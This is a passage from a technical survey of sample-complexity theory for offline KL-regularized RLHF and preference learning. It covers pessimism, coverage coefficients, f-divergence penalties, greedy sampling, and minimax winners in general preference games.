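where Var_t(e) is the variance of the error among responses that π_t gives to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, introduced a slightly looser form of this bound, with the mean of e² in place of half the variance. Fitting n comparisons brings the mean-square error down in proportion to 1/n. The final error therefore falls as 1/n too, where the analyses of plain reward get only 1/√n.

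### From 1/ε² to 1/ε

In 2023, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* gave the first offline guarantee for this objective with comparison data. It assumes the BTL model and rewards that are linear in known features. Its pessimistic learner needs coverage of only the comparator, but it takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, trace the slow rate to the standard pessimism argument, where the KL terms cancel and leave the average of r* − r̂ over the comparator's responses. This average is linear in the reward error, so the argument does not exploit the penalty's curvature.

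Zhao, Ye and colleagues reached order 1/ε in 2024, but under all-policy coverage. Their coefficient D² bounds how far two candidate reward functions can differ on any single response, relative to how much they differ on the reference's responses:

{r(x,a) − r′(x,a)}² ≤ D² · E_ref[(r − r′)²].

For comparisons, the inequality has a constant subtracted for each prompt on the left and the variance on the right. With linear rewards, D² measures how well the reference covers every direction in feature space, and for a well-chosen reference it is of order d, the number of features. The condition must hold for every response because the bound uses the variance under π_t, and π_t depends on the unknown error.

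The paper's own algorithm is not offline. It fits a reward to comparisons between responses from the reference policy, tilts the reference by that reward, collects new comparisons between responses from the tilted policy, and refits. Ignoring logarithms and a factor exponential in the reward range, it needs about D²/β² + 1/(βε) comparisons, versus D²/(βε) without the second round. With D² = 1,000, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, it needs 110,000 comparisons instead of 10 million. The second round helps because its labels come from a policy already close to the comparator, so coverage adds to the number of comparisons instead of multiplying it.

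They also improve the KL-ball result of Song and colleagues. For the same two-round algorithm, the number of comparisons grows as C_KL/(βε), instead of the C_KL²/ε² implied by the earlier bound.

### Where pessimism enters the proof

In 2025, Zhao, Ji and colleagues combined the two advantages, achieving a sample complexity of order 1/ε under single-policy coverage. Their algorithm fits a reward by maximum likelihood, subtracts a penalty Γ(x,a) from each response's estimated reward, and tilts the reference policy by the result. The penalty is proportional to D(x,a)·√(log N/n), where N is the covering number of the reward class (in effect its size) and D(x,a) is the coefficient above for a single response.

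Overestimating the reward of a rare response can do much more harm than underestimating it. Suppose all responses have the same true reward, β = 0.1, and the reference policy gives one response with probability 0.0001. If the estimated reward is off by 1 for that response and exact for the rest, its mean-square error under the reference policy is only 0.0001. If the estimate is too high, the tilted policy gives the response 69% of the time and loses 0.57 in the KL-penalized objective. If it is too low, the policy almost never gives the response and loses only 0.00001.

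Pessimism makes every error point in the harmless direction. With high probability the penalised estimate is nowhere above the truth, so e ≤ 0 for every response. (With comparisons this holds up to a constant for each prompt, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised.) Moving from the comparator π_0 towards the output π_1 multiplies each response's weight by a factor proportional to exp(t·e/β), which takes weight away from the responses with the largest errors. The average of e² under π_t can therefore only fall as t grows. Formally, its derivative is the covariance of e² and e divided by β, and that covariance is never positive when e ≤ 0. The worst policy on the path is the comparator itself, so

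J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (1/β)·E_π*[e²] ≤ (4/β)·E_π*[Γ²].

Only errors on the comparator's responses remain, and they are still squared. By Theorem 2.10 (2025), the learner needs about D²(π*)·log N/(βε) samples with observed rewards, where D²(π*) is the average of D²(x,a) over the comparator's responses. Theorem F.4 (2025) gives the same rate when the data are comparisons instead of observed rewards.

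The coefficient D²(π*) can be much larger or much smaller than the density ratio. If rewards are unrestricted and there is one prompt, it is the sum of π*(a)/π_ref(a) over all responses. This sum equals the number of possible responses even when the comparator equals the reference, which would be too large to be useful for text. The coefficient can be smaller when responses share features. Suppose three responses have features (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and the reference rarely gives the third. The third response's density ratio can be arbitrarily large, but its reward is the sum of the other two, and D²(π*) stays below 16.

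### How much coverage and penalty the fast rate needs

Theorem 2.11 (2025) shows that the dependence on coverage cannot be dropped. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the largest density ratio of the comparator be at most C, for any C between 2 and e^(1/(4β)). Then for small ε, every algorithm needs at least of order

min{1/(βε), 1/ε²} · C · log N

samples on some problem. In the construction, each prompt has a common response and a rare one, which the reference gives with probability 1/C. The rare response has a higher reward, by just enough that the comparator splits its probability about evenly between the two. With β = 0.1 and C = 11, the difference is 0.23. The rare response's reward is then shifted up or down by a small amount, and only one sample in C carries any information about which. A lower bound for comparisons has the same C/(βε) dependence when ε is small.

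In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) determine when the fast rate applies to problems with S prompts, A unrelated responses and observed rewards. A pessimistic learner's error is about SAC/(βn) when β is at least √(SAC/n), and about √(SAC/n) when β is smaller. Lower bounds match both expressions up to logarithmic factors. With SAC = 100 and n = 10,000, the threshold is β = 0.1. The same group's earlier upper bounds covered only the stronger penalties.

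The slow rate has the form c₁C₁/ε² and the fast rate has the form c₂C₂/(βε), where C₁ and C₂ are the coverage coefficients, and c₁ and c₂ combine logarithms, numerical constants and the factor for the reward range.

| Rate | Samples for ε = 0.01 | Samples for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, any β | 10,000·c₁C₁ | 1,000,000·c₁C₁ |
| Fast, β = 1 | 100·c₂C₂ | 1,000·c₂C₂ |
| Fast, β = 0.1 | 1,000·c₂C₂ | 10,000·c₂C₂ |
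| Fast, β = 0.01 | 10,000·c₂C₂ | 100,000·c₂C₂ |

If the constants are equal, the fast rate at ε = 0.01 requires a tenth as many samples as the slow rate when β = 0.1, and the same number when β = 0.01. The coefficients also change along the rows, because a smaller β moves the comparator further from the reference.

The KL penalty does not speed up learning when performance is measured by reward alone. If π̂ is within ε of the best penalised value, its true reward falls short of any other policy π′ by at most ε + β·KL(π′‖π_ref). To bring the second term down to ε, β must be about ε/KL(π′‖π_ref), and the 1/(βε) rate then becomes the slow rate, KL(π′‖π_ref)/ε².

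### Penalties with more curvature than KL

The same 2025 paper replaces KL with other f-divergences, which are penalties of the form E_ref[f(w)], where w is the density ratio π/π_ref. If the second derivative of f is at least α > 0 everywhere, on the order of log N/(αβε) samples are enough. This bound has no coverage coefficient, and the learner uses no pessimism. There is a lower bound of the same order. The chi-squared penalty, f(w) = ½(w − 1)², meets the condition with α = 1, and the mixed penalty behind χPO also meets it. KL does not, because the second derivative of f(w) = w·log w is 1/w, which approaches zero as w grows.

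Under the chi-squared penalty, the best policy has density ratio π/π_ref = max{0, (r − λ)/β}, where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Overrating a response by a small amount e therefore raises its probability by at most π_ref·e/β. Under the KL penalty, the increase can be about π·e/β, and π may be thousands of times π_ref. The loss under the chi-squared penalty thus depends on the error over reference responses, which can be controlled directly with the data.

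The bound no longer depends on coverage because the comparator is closer to the data. In the one-in-a-million example, the KL comparator gave the good response 2.2% of the time, while the chi-squared comparator gives it about 11 times in a million. Huang and colleagues measure success by reward without a penalty, so their bound still depends on the comparator's concentrability coefficient.

Simulations with observed rewards match these rates. In two-response problems, the error fell roughly as 1/n for both the KL and chi-squared penalties. In a linear problem with 100 responses and 20 features, the KL error curves for different data policies stayed a steady distance apart, while the chi-squared curves nearly coincided at large n.

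*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains a sample complexity of order 1/ε for the swapped divergence KL(π_ref‖π), which Liu and colleagues add to DPO through a supervised loss. It also uses pessimism and needs the data to cover only the comparator policy, but the proof has to decompose the suboptimality differently.

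### Dropping pessimism

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, return to the simplest method, which fits a reward to the comparisons and tilts the reference policy by the estimate, with no penalty for uncertainty. Their argument uses the fact that every policy on the path from comparator to output has a density ratio to the reference of at most exp(R_max/β). The reward estimate's mean squared error under any of these policies is therefore at most exp(R_max/β) times its mean squared error under the reference.

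With rewards between 0 and 1, Theorem 4 (2025) requires

n ≥ (6/β)·e^(2/β + 1)·C_pair·log(|R|/δ)/ε

comparisons. The coefficient C_pair is the largest value of π_ref(a|x)·π_ref(b|x) divided by the probability that the data compare a with b. The data must therefore cover the reference policy paired with itself, and C_pair is 1 if both responses come from the reference. (The printed definition uses the empirical distributions of the responses. Read literally, it would make C_pair infinite whenever the sample missed a possible response.) Wu and colleagues call this single-policy coverage. But covering the reference here also covers every candidate policy up to an exponential factor, so the condition amounts to all-policy coverage of a restricted class.

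The exponential factor is mild only when the penalty is strong. With ε = 0.01, the theorem requires about 12,000·log(|R|/δ) comparisons at β = 1 and 8 × 10¹²·log(|R|/δ) at β = 0.1. Pessimism replaces this factor with the actual coverage of the comparator. Some exponential dependence on 1/β remains for any method on the worst problems, because the lower bound above allows C to be as large as e^(1/(4β)).

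This is consistent with the failure of the greedy policy in the linear analysis, because the two analyses use "greedy" for different policies. Zhu and colleagues' greedy policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest estimate. Wu and colleagues' policy spreads its probability across responses and approaches Zhu and colleagues' policy only as β goes to zero, where Wu and colleagues' bound becomes infinite. The four-response example also violates Wu and colleagues' data condition. Only one of its n comparisons includes response 3 and none includes response 4, so C_pair is infinite for a reference policy that can produce all four responses.

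The two-prompt problem of Huang and colleagues does meet the condition, since its pairs come from the reference. The KL-penalised policy fails on the first prompt if β is at most 1/(2 log n), and for such β the factor e^(2/β) is at least n⁴, so the new bound is vacuous. If β is larger, the policy fails on the second prompt because the penalty keeps it too close to the reference, and J_β does not count this failure as a loss.

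Wu and colleagues' experiments compared greedy sampling with optimistic alternatives in online learning, using β = 1 and six responses. Greedy sampling accumulated slightly more regret, but its regret grew at a similar rate. At β = 1 no density ratio exceeds 2.7, so the experiments do not test settings where the exponential factor matters.

### Several steps, and data from another policy

*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, October 2026) extended the fast rate to decisions over H steps, for finitely many states and actions. Q-learning estimates the long-run value Q(s,a) of each action in each state, updating it one recorded transition at a time. On the n-th visit to a state and action, it moves the estimate a fraction (H + 1)/(H + n) of the way towards the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The new version replaces the standard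 estimate of that next-state value, the largest Q among the actions, with β·log E_ref[exp(Q/β)], the best value after the KL penalty.

With S states, A actions and per-step rewards between 0 and 1, the version without pessimism needs of order

e^(H(H+1)/β)·H⁸·SAC/(βε)

samples, apart from logarithms. A pessimistic version needs H⁷·SAC/(βε). At β = 1 and H = 5, the exponential factor alone is about 10¹³. It is so large because a density ratio of up to exp((H − h + 1)/β) at step h multiplies across the steps. Pessimism is thus unnecessary for the 1/ε rate, but leaving it out makes the guarantee useless for all but short problems or strong penalties.

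The coefficient C is the largest ratio between how often the comparator and the data policy visit a state and action. Hao and colleagues let the data policy differ from the reference, which the single-step fast-rate analyses of Zhao, Ji and colleagues and of Ji and colleagues do not. The comparator gives some probability to every action that the reference can take, so C is finite only if the data include all these actions, even bad ones, in the states that the comparator visits. Data from the reference meet this condition automatically, but with other data C can be infinite however strong the penalty is.

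The theorem assumes that the learner observes rewards, so it does not cover comparisons. It does allow the reference policy to differ from the data, which is common in preference datasets such as UltraFeedback. In a single-step problem, the comparator's density ratio to the data is at most exp(R_max/β) times the largest density ratio of the reference to the data. If that largest ratio is 1,000, the limit rises from 22,000 to 22 million.

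## Preferences that no reward function explains

Nearly every guarantee so far assumes that the judgments come from a reward function. Suppose three people judge responses A, B and C to one prompt. One ranks them A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but if one of the three, picked at random, judges each pair, then A beats B two thirds of the time, B beats C two thirds of the time, and C beats A two thirds of the time. Under the BTL model, the response with the higher reward wins more than half the time. A's reward would therefore have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible.

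The BTL model can still be fitted to pairs from the first section's reference policy, which samples A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, but the result is misleading. Most informative pairs compare A with B, and maximum likelihood ranks A first. The fitted model predicts that C beats A 47% of the time, when the true rate is 67%. More data from the same policy do not correct this error, so a greedy learner still chooses A.

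### A policy that no other policy beats

The general preference model assumes only that each pair of responses has some win probability, and that the probabilities of "a beats b" and "b beats a" sum to one. Huang and colleagues rescale this probability to ℓ(x,a,b) = 2·P(a beats b | x) − 1, which is 1 if a always wins, 0 for a tie and −1 if a always loses. For two policies, ℓ(π,π′) is the average of ℓ(x,a,b) when π and π′ answer the same prompts.

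Without rewards, a policy has no value J(π), so a two-player game defines the goal. One player picks a policy π, the other picks a challenger π′, and the first player receives the payoff ℓ(π,π′). The minimax winner π_MW is the policy with the best payoff against its strongest challenger. Because the game is symmetric, that payoff is zero when all policies are allowed, so no policy beats the winner more than half the time. Both players choosing the winner is a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by changing policy alone.

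In the cycle above, the winner gives each response a third of the time. If A instead beats B 90% of the time and the other two probabilities are 60%, the winner gives C two thirds of the time and A and B a sixth each. Giving C less often would let a policy that always answers A win more than half the time. When a reward function explains the preferences, the winner gives the highest-reward response to each prompt.

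Huang and colleagues measure error by the duality gap,

DG(π) = max over π′ of ℓ(π′,π) − min over π′ of ℓ(π,π′).

By symmetry this is twice the strongest challenger's payoff against π. A gap of 0.5 means that some challenger wins 62.5% of the time.

### Why the data must include the challengers

A reward function links comparisons to each other. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the BTL model implies that A beats C 84% of the time, even if nobody compared A with C. Without a reward function, the first two results don't determine whether A beats C. If A beats C, the winning policy always gives A, and if C beats A, it is a mixture of all three. In a dataset that is half A–B pairs and half B–C pairs, the policy that always gives A has a density ratio of only 4, but the data don't show whether C beats A.

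Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, identified the coverage that such games need when decisions are successive and the data record both players' actions and the payoffs. Their condition, unilateral concentration, requires the data to cover every pair of strategies in which one player follows the equilibrium, whatever the other does. Under this condition, their pessimistic algorithm has a duality gap of order √(C*SABH³/n), up to logarithmic factors. Here C* is the largest density ratio over those pairs, S is the number of states, A and B are the two players' numbers of actions, and H is the number of steps.

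Their Theorem 3.3 (2022) shows that a single gap in this coverage can make the problem unsolvable. It uses two games with two actions per player and a dataset that covers three of the four action pairs. The games have the same payoffs on those three pairs, but the fourth pair's payoff is 0 in one game and 1 in the other, which changes the equilibrium. Any algorithm's output has a duality gap of at least 0.25 in one of the games, however large the dataset.

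For the three responses, the preferences determine which pairs the data must include. If A beats both of the others, the data must include A–B and A–C pairs but need not include B–C pairs. In a cycle, the winner uses all three responses, so the data must include all three pairs. If one of 1,000 responses beats all the others, 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs are enough.

When both responses in each pair come independently from the reference policy, Huang and colleagues write the coefficient as

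C_uni = max of π(a|x)·π_MW(b|x) / (π_ref(a|x)·π_ref(b|x)),

over all prompts, responses and challengers π. For a single prompt this is the product of two numbers: the largest density ratio of any policy and the largest density ratio of the winner. With the reference probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, it is 100 × 1.67 = 167 if A beats both others, and 100 × 33.3 = 3,333 in the cycle. (The second figure comes from comparing C with itself, which is always a tie. Without self-comparisons, it would be about 85.)

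### Four responses where covering the winner is not enough

The payoffs in Cui and Du's example don't have the symmetry of a preference game, where ℓ(a,b) = −ℓ(b,a), so Huang and colleagues prove a separate result. Their Theorem 7.1 (2024) gives two problems in which a winner's largest density ratio is 2, but no algorithm can solve both, however much data it has.

Consider two problems that share one prompt, four responses (A, B, C and D) and a reference policy that gives A and B half the time each and never gives C or D. In both problems, when any two of A, B and C are compared, each response wins with probability 1/2. The problems differ only in the results of comparisons against D.

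| | A against D | B against D | C against D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | tie | always loses | always wins |
| Problem 2 | always loses | tie | always loses |

The policy that always gives A is a winner in problem 1, and the policy that always gives B is a winner in problem 2. The data contain only comparisons between A and B, which each response wins half the time, so the data look the same in both problems. Always giving D is not safe either, because D always loses to C in problem 1.

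Theorem 7.1 states that the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in one of the problems, but the example supports a stronger bound of 1/2. If π(a) is the probability that the chosen policy gives response a, its gap is 2·max{π(B) − π(C), π(D)} in problem 1 and 2·(π(A) + π(C)) in problem 2. No choice of probabilities makes both gaps smaller than 1/2. The policy that minimizes the larger gap gives B with probability 1/2 and C and D with probability 1/4 each, and in either problem some other policy beats it 62.5% of the time.

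A reward function would rule out this example. If A, B and C tie, they have equal rewards, so D must be better than, worse than or equal to all three. Always giving A would then match every policy that the data cover. If D were better, a single-policy guarantee would not require matching it. In the game, by contrast, the strongest challenger can use D whether or not the data include it.

If the reference policy gave D once in a million responses, telling the two problems apart would take on the order of a million pairs, enough to include D. The winner's density ratio would still be about 2.

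### Self-play with a fitted preference model

Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm, an iterative version of χPO. It first fits a preference function ℓ̂ by least squares, choosing the candidate function whose predictions for the labelled pairs are closest to 1, the value for a certain win. The algorithm uses only win probabilities, so it never inverts the sigmoid, and its bound has no factor exponential in the reward range.

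The algorithm then improves a policy against itself for T rounds, starting from the reference. In each round:

1. It draws an opposing response b from the current policy and uses ℓ̂(x,a,b) as the reward of each response a.
2. It finds the policy that maximises this reward minus two penalties, one for distance from the reference (the mixed chi-squared penalty of χPO) and one for distance from the current policy.

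The second step is a regression on m unlabelled pairs of reference responses, so the algorithm doesn't have to search a confidence set. Huang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier pessimistic method for general preferences that requires such a search. The algorithm outputs an equal mixture of the T policies.

In the cycle, C earns a high reward when the policy leans towards A, and B earns a high reward when the policy leans towards C. The policies can keep moving around the cycle, but no challenger should clearly beat their average, because it would have earned a high reward over many rounds and the updates would have moved towards it.

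Theorem 7.2 (2024) bounds the duality gap, with high probability and up to a constant, by the smallest value over C ≥ 1 of

G(C) + C·(V_max·log(|Π|/δ)/√m + log(|Π||𝓛|/δ)/√n).

|Π| and |𝓛| are the numbers of candidate policies and preference functions, and V_max limits the implicit rewards, as in χPO. G(C) compares two challengers to the chosen policy, the strongest of all and the strongest whose chi-squared divergence from the reference is at most C on every prompt. It is the difference between their payoffs. Suppose the strongest challenger wins 56% of the time but needs C = 10,000, while another wins 55% of the time and needs only C = 4. Then G(4) is 0.02, and the bound is 0.02 plus four times the statistical error instead of 10,000 times.

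For a fixed C with G(C) = 0, the number of comparisons needed for a gap of ε grows as C²/ε². (The discussion after the theorem says C/ε², which does not follow from the bound.)

In the proof, the error of ℓ̂ on a match between a challenger and the learned policy scales with the square root of the product of their coverage coefficients. The pessimistic chi-squared penalty offsets the learned policy's coefficient, as it does in χPO, but it cannot offset the challenger's because the learner does not choose the challenger.

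### Where local coverage fits

Huang and colleagues' condition, local coverage, holds when every policy has an approximate best response that the data cover. If a reward function explains the preferences, the best response to any policy is to give the highest-reward response to each prompt, so local coverage requires little more than coverage of the optimal policy. In a cycle, any of the three responses can be the best response, so the data may need to cover all of them.

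The table gives the largest density ratio under each condition, with the same reference probabilities as before. The middle column is for the case where a reward function ranks A first.

| What the data must cover | A is best | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| The winner alone (single-policy) | 1.67 | 33 |
| The best responses (local) | 1.67 | up to 100 |
| Every response (all-policy) | 100 | 100 |
| Every response paired with the winner (unilateral) | 167 | 3,333 |
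| Every pair of responses | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Cui and Du's unilateral coverage is a stronger condition here than all-policy coverage. One reference policy produces both responses in a pair, so data that cover every challenger must contain every response. Unilateral coverage requires fewer pairs when someone chooses them by hand and can compare every response with the likely winner.

Local coverage is compatible with Cui and Du's claim that unilateral concentration is the minimal assumption. Their lower bound allows any payoff for the missing pair, while local coverage restricts the preferences themselves by ruling out strong challengers that the data don't cover. In problem 2 of the four-response example, local coverage fails for a learner that always gives A, because D beats A every time and no covered response does. Cui and Du also note that conditions of this kind are only partly ordered,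 so there can be more than one minimal condition.

### A KL penalty in place of pessimism

If the objective includes a KL penalty, the penalty applies to challengers too, so none of them gains by moving far from the reference. Wu and colleagues use this to show that greedy sampling also reaches the 1/ε rate under general preferences, though with a factor of e^(8/β) where their BTL bound has e^(2/β). Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, prove a 1/n rate without pessimism for two-player zero-sum games. Their proof relies on the symmetry of the game, and their guarantee for the self-play algorithm covers its final policy instead of an average.

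Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, drop the zero-sum assumption. They allow m players, each with a separate reward and a KL penalty towards a known reference policy. Their method, GANE, fits each player's reward by least squares and returns a Nash equilibrium of the fitted, penalised game. Theorem 4.2 (2026) bounds the total that players could gain by deviating alone by order

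(m/β)·e^(m/β)·C_ref·log|Q|/n,

up to logarithms, where |Q| is the number of candidate reward functions. The coefficient C_ref covers every policy of one player while the others follow the reference.

The fast rate arises because two errors in the fitted reward cancel to first order, leaving only squared terms. A player's possible gain from deviating contains the error at the player's own policy and the error at the best response to the others, and these two policies are the same in the fitted game. The cancellation requires the players to act independently. If their actions can depend on a shared signal, the two errors fall on different distributions, and Chen and Zhang's bound returns to 1/√n. They study that case because computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable for general games.

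Their data contain observed rewards instead of comparisons, but the preference game fits the same model because its payoff is a win probability and each label is a noisy observation of that payoff. With two players, C_ref = 100, ε = 0.01 and the constant set to one, the theorem's bound is about 150,000·log|Q| comparisons at β = 1 and 10¹⁴·log|Q| at β = 0.1.

The guarantee is also relative to the penalised equilibrium, which can be easy to beat. In the cycle, with the reference probabilities above and β = 1, that equilibrium gives A 64% of the time, B 35% and C 1%. A policy that always gives A beats it 56% of the time.

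### Is the condition circular?

Chen and Zhang object that unilateral concentrability is circular. The coefficient is defined by the equilibrium, so a learner would have to know the equilibrium to tell whether the data are good enough to learn it. They replace it with C_ref, which depends only on the known reference policy and which they say can be estimated.

A developer cannot use the equilibrium coverage condition to judge a dataset without knowing the equilibrium. Single-policy coverage of an unknown optimum has the same problem, because nobody can compute C^π* without knowing π*. The theorems are still not circular, since "if the data cover the equilibrium, the algorithm finds it" can be true whether or not anyone can check the premise.

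The objection matters less there, because the stronger single-policy theorems hold for every comparator at once. A developer can pick any known policy, compute its density ratios to the reference and bound how far the output can fall short of it. Only the distance to the true optimum remains unknown. Similarly for games, the proof of Theorem 7.2 bounds how much any challenger with divergence up to C can beat the output, without using the equilibrium, and leaves only G(C) unknown. The objection matters more when an algorithm needs the unknown coefficient as an input, as χPO does for its best β and APPO does for its penalty weight λ.

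Anchoring to the reference policy makes the coefficient checkable but larger. When both responses in a pair come from the reference policy, C_ref is the all-policy coefficient. If any policy is allowed, the coefficient is 100 in the three-response example and far too large to be useful for long texts. Wu and colleagues avoid this requirement in the two-player preference game, but their exponential factor is larger.
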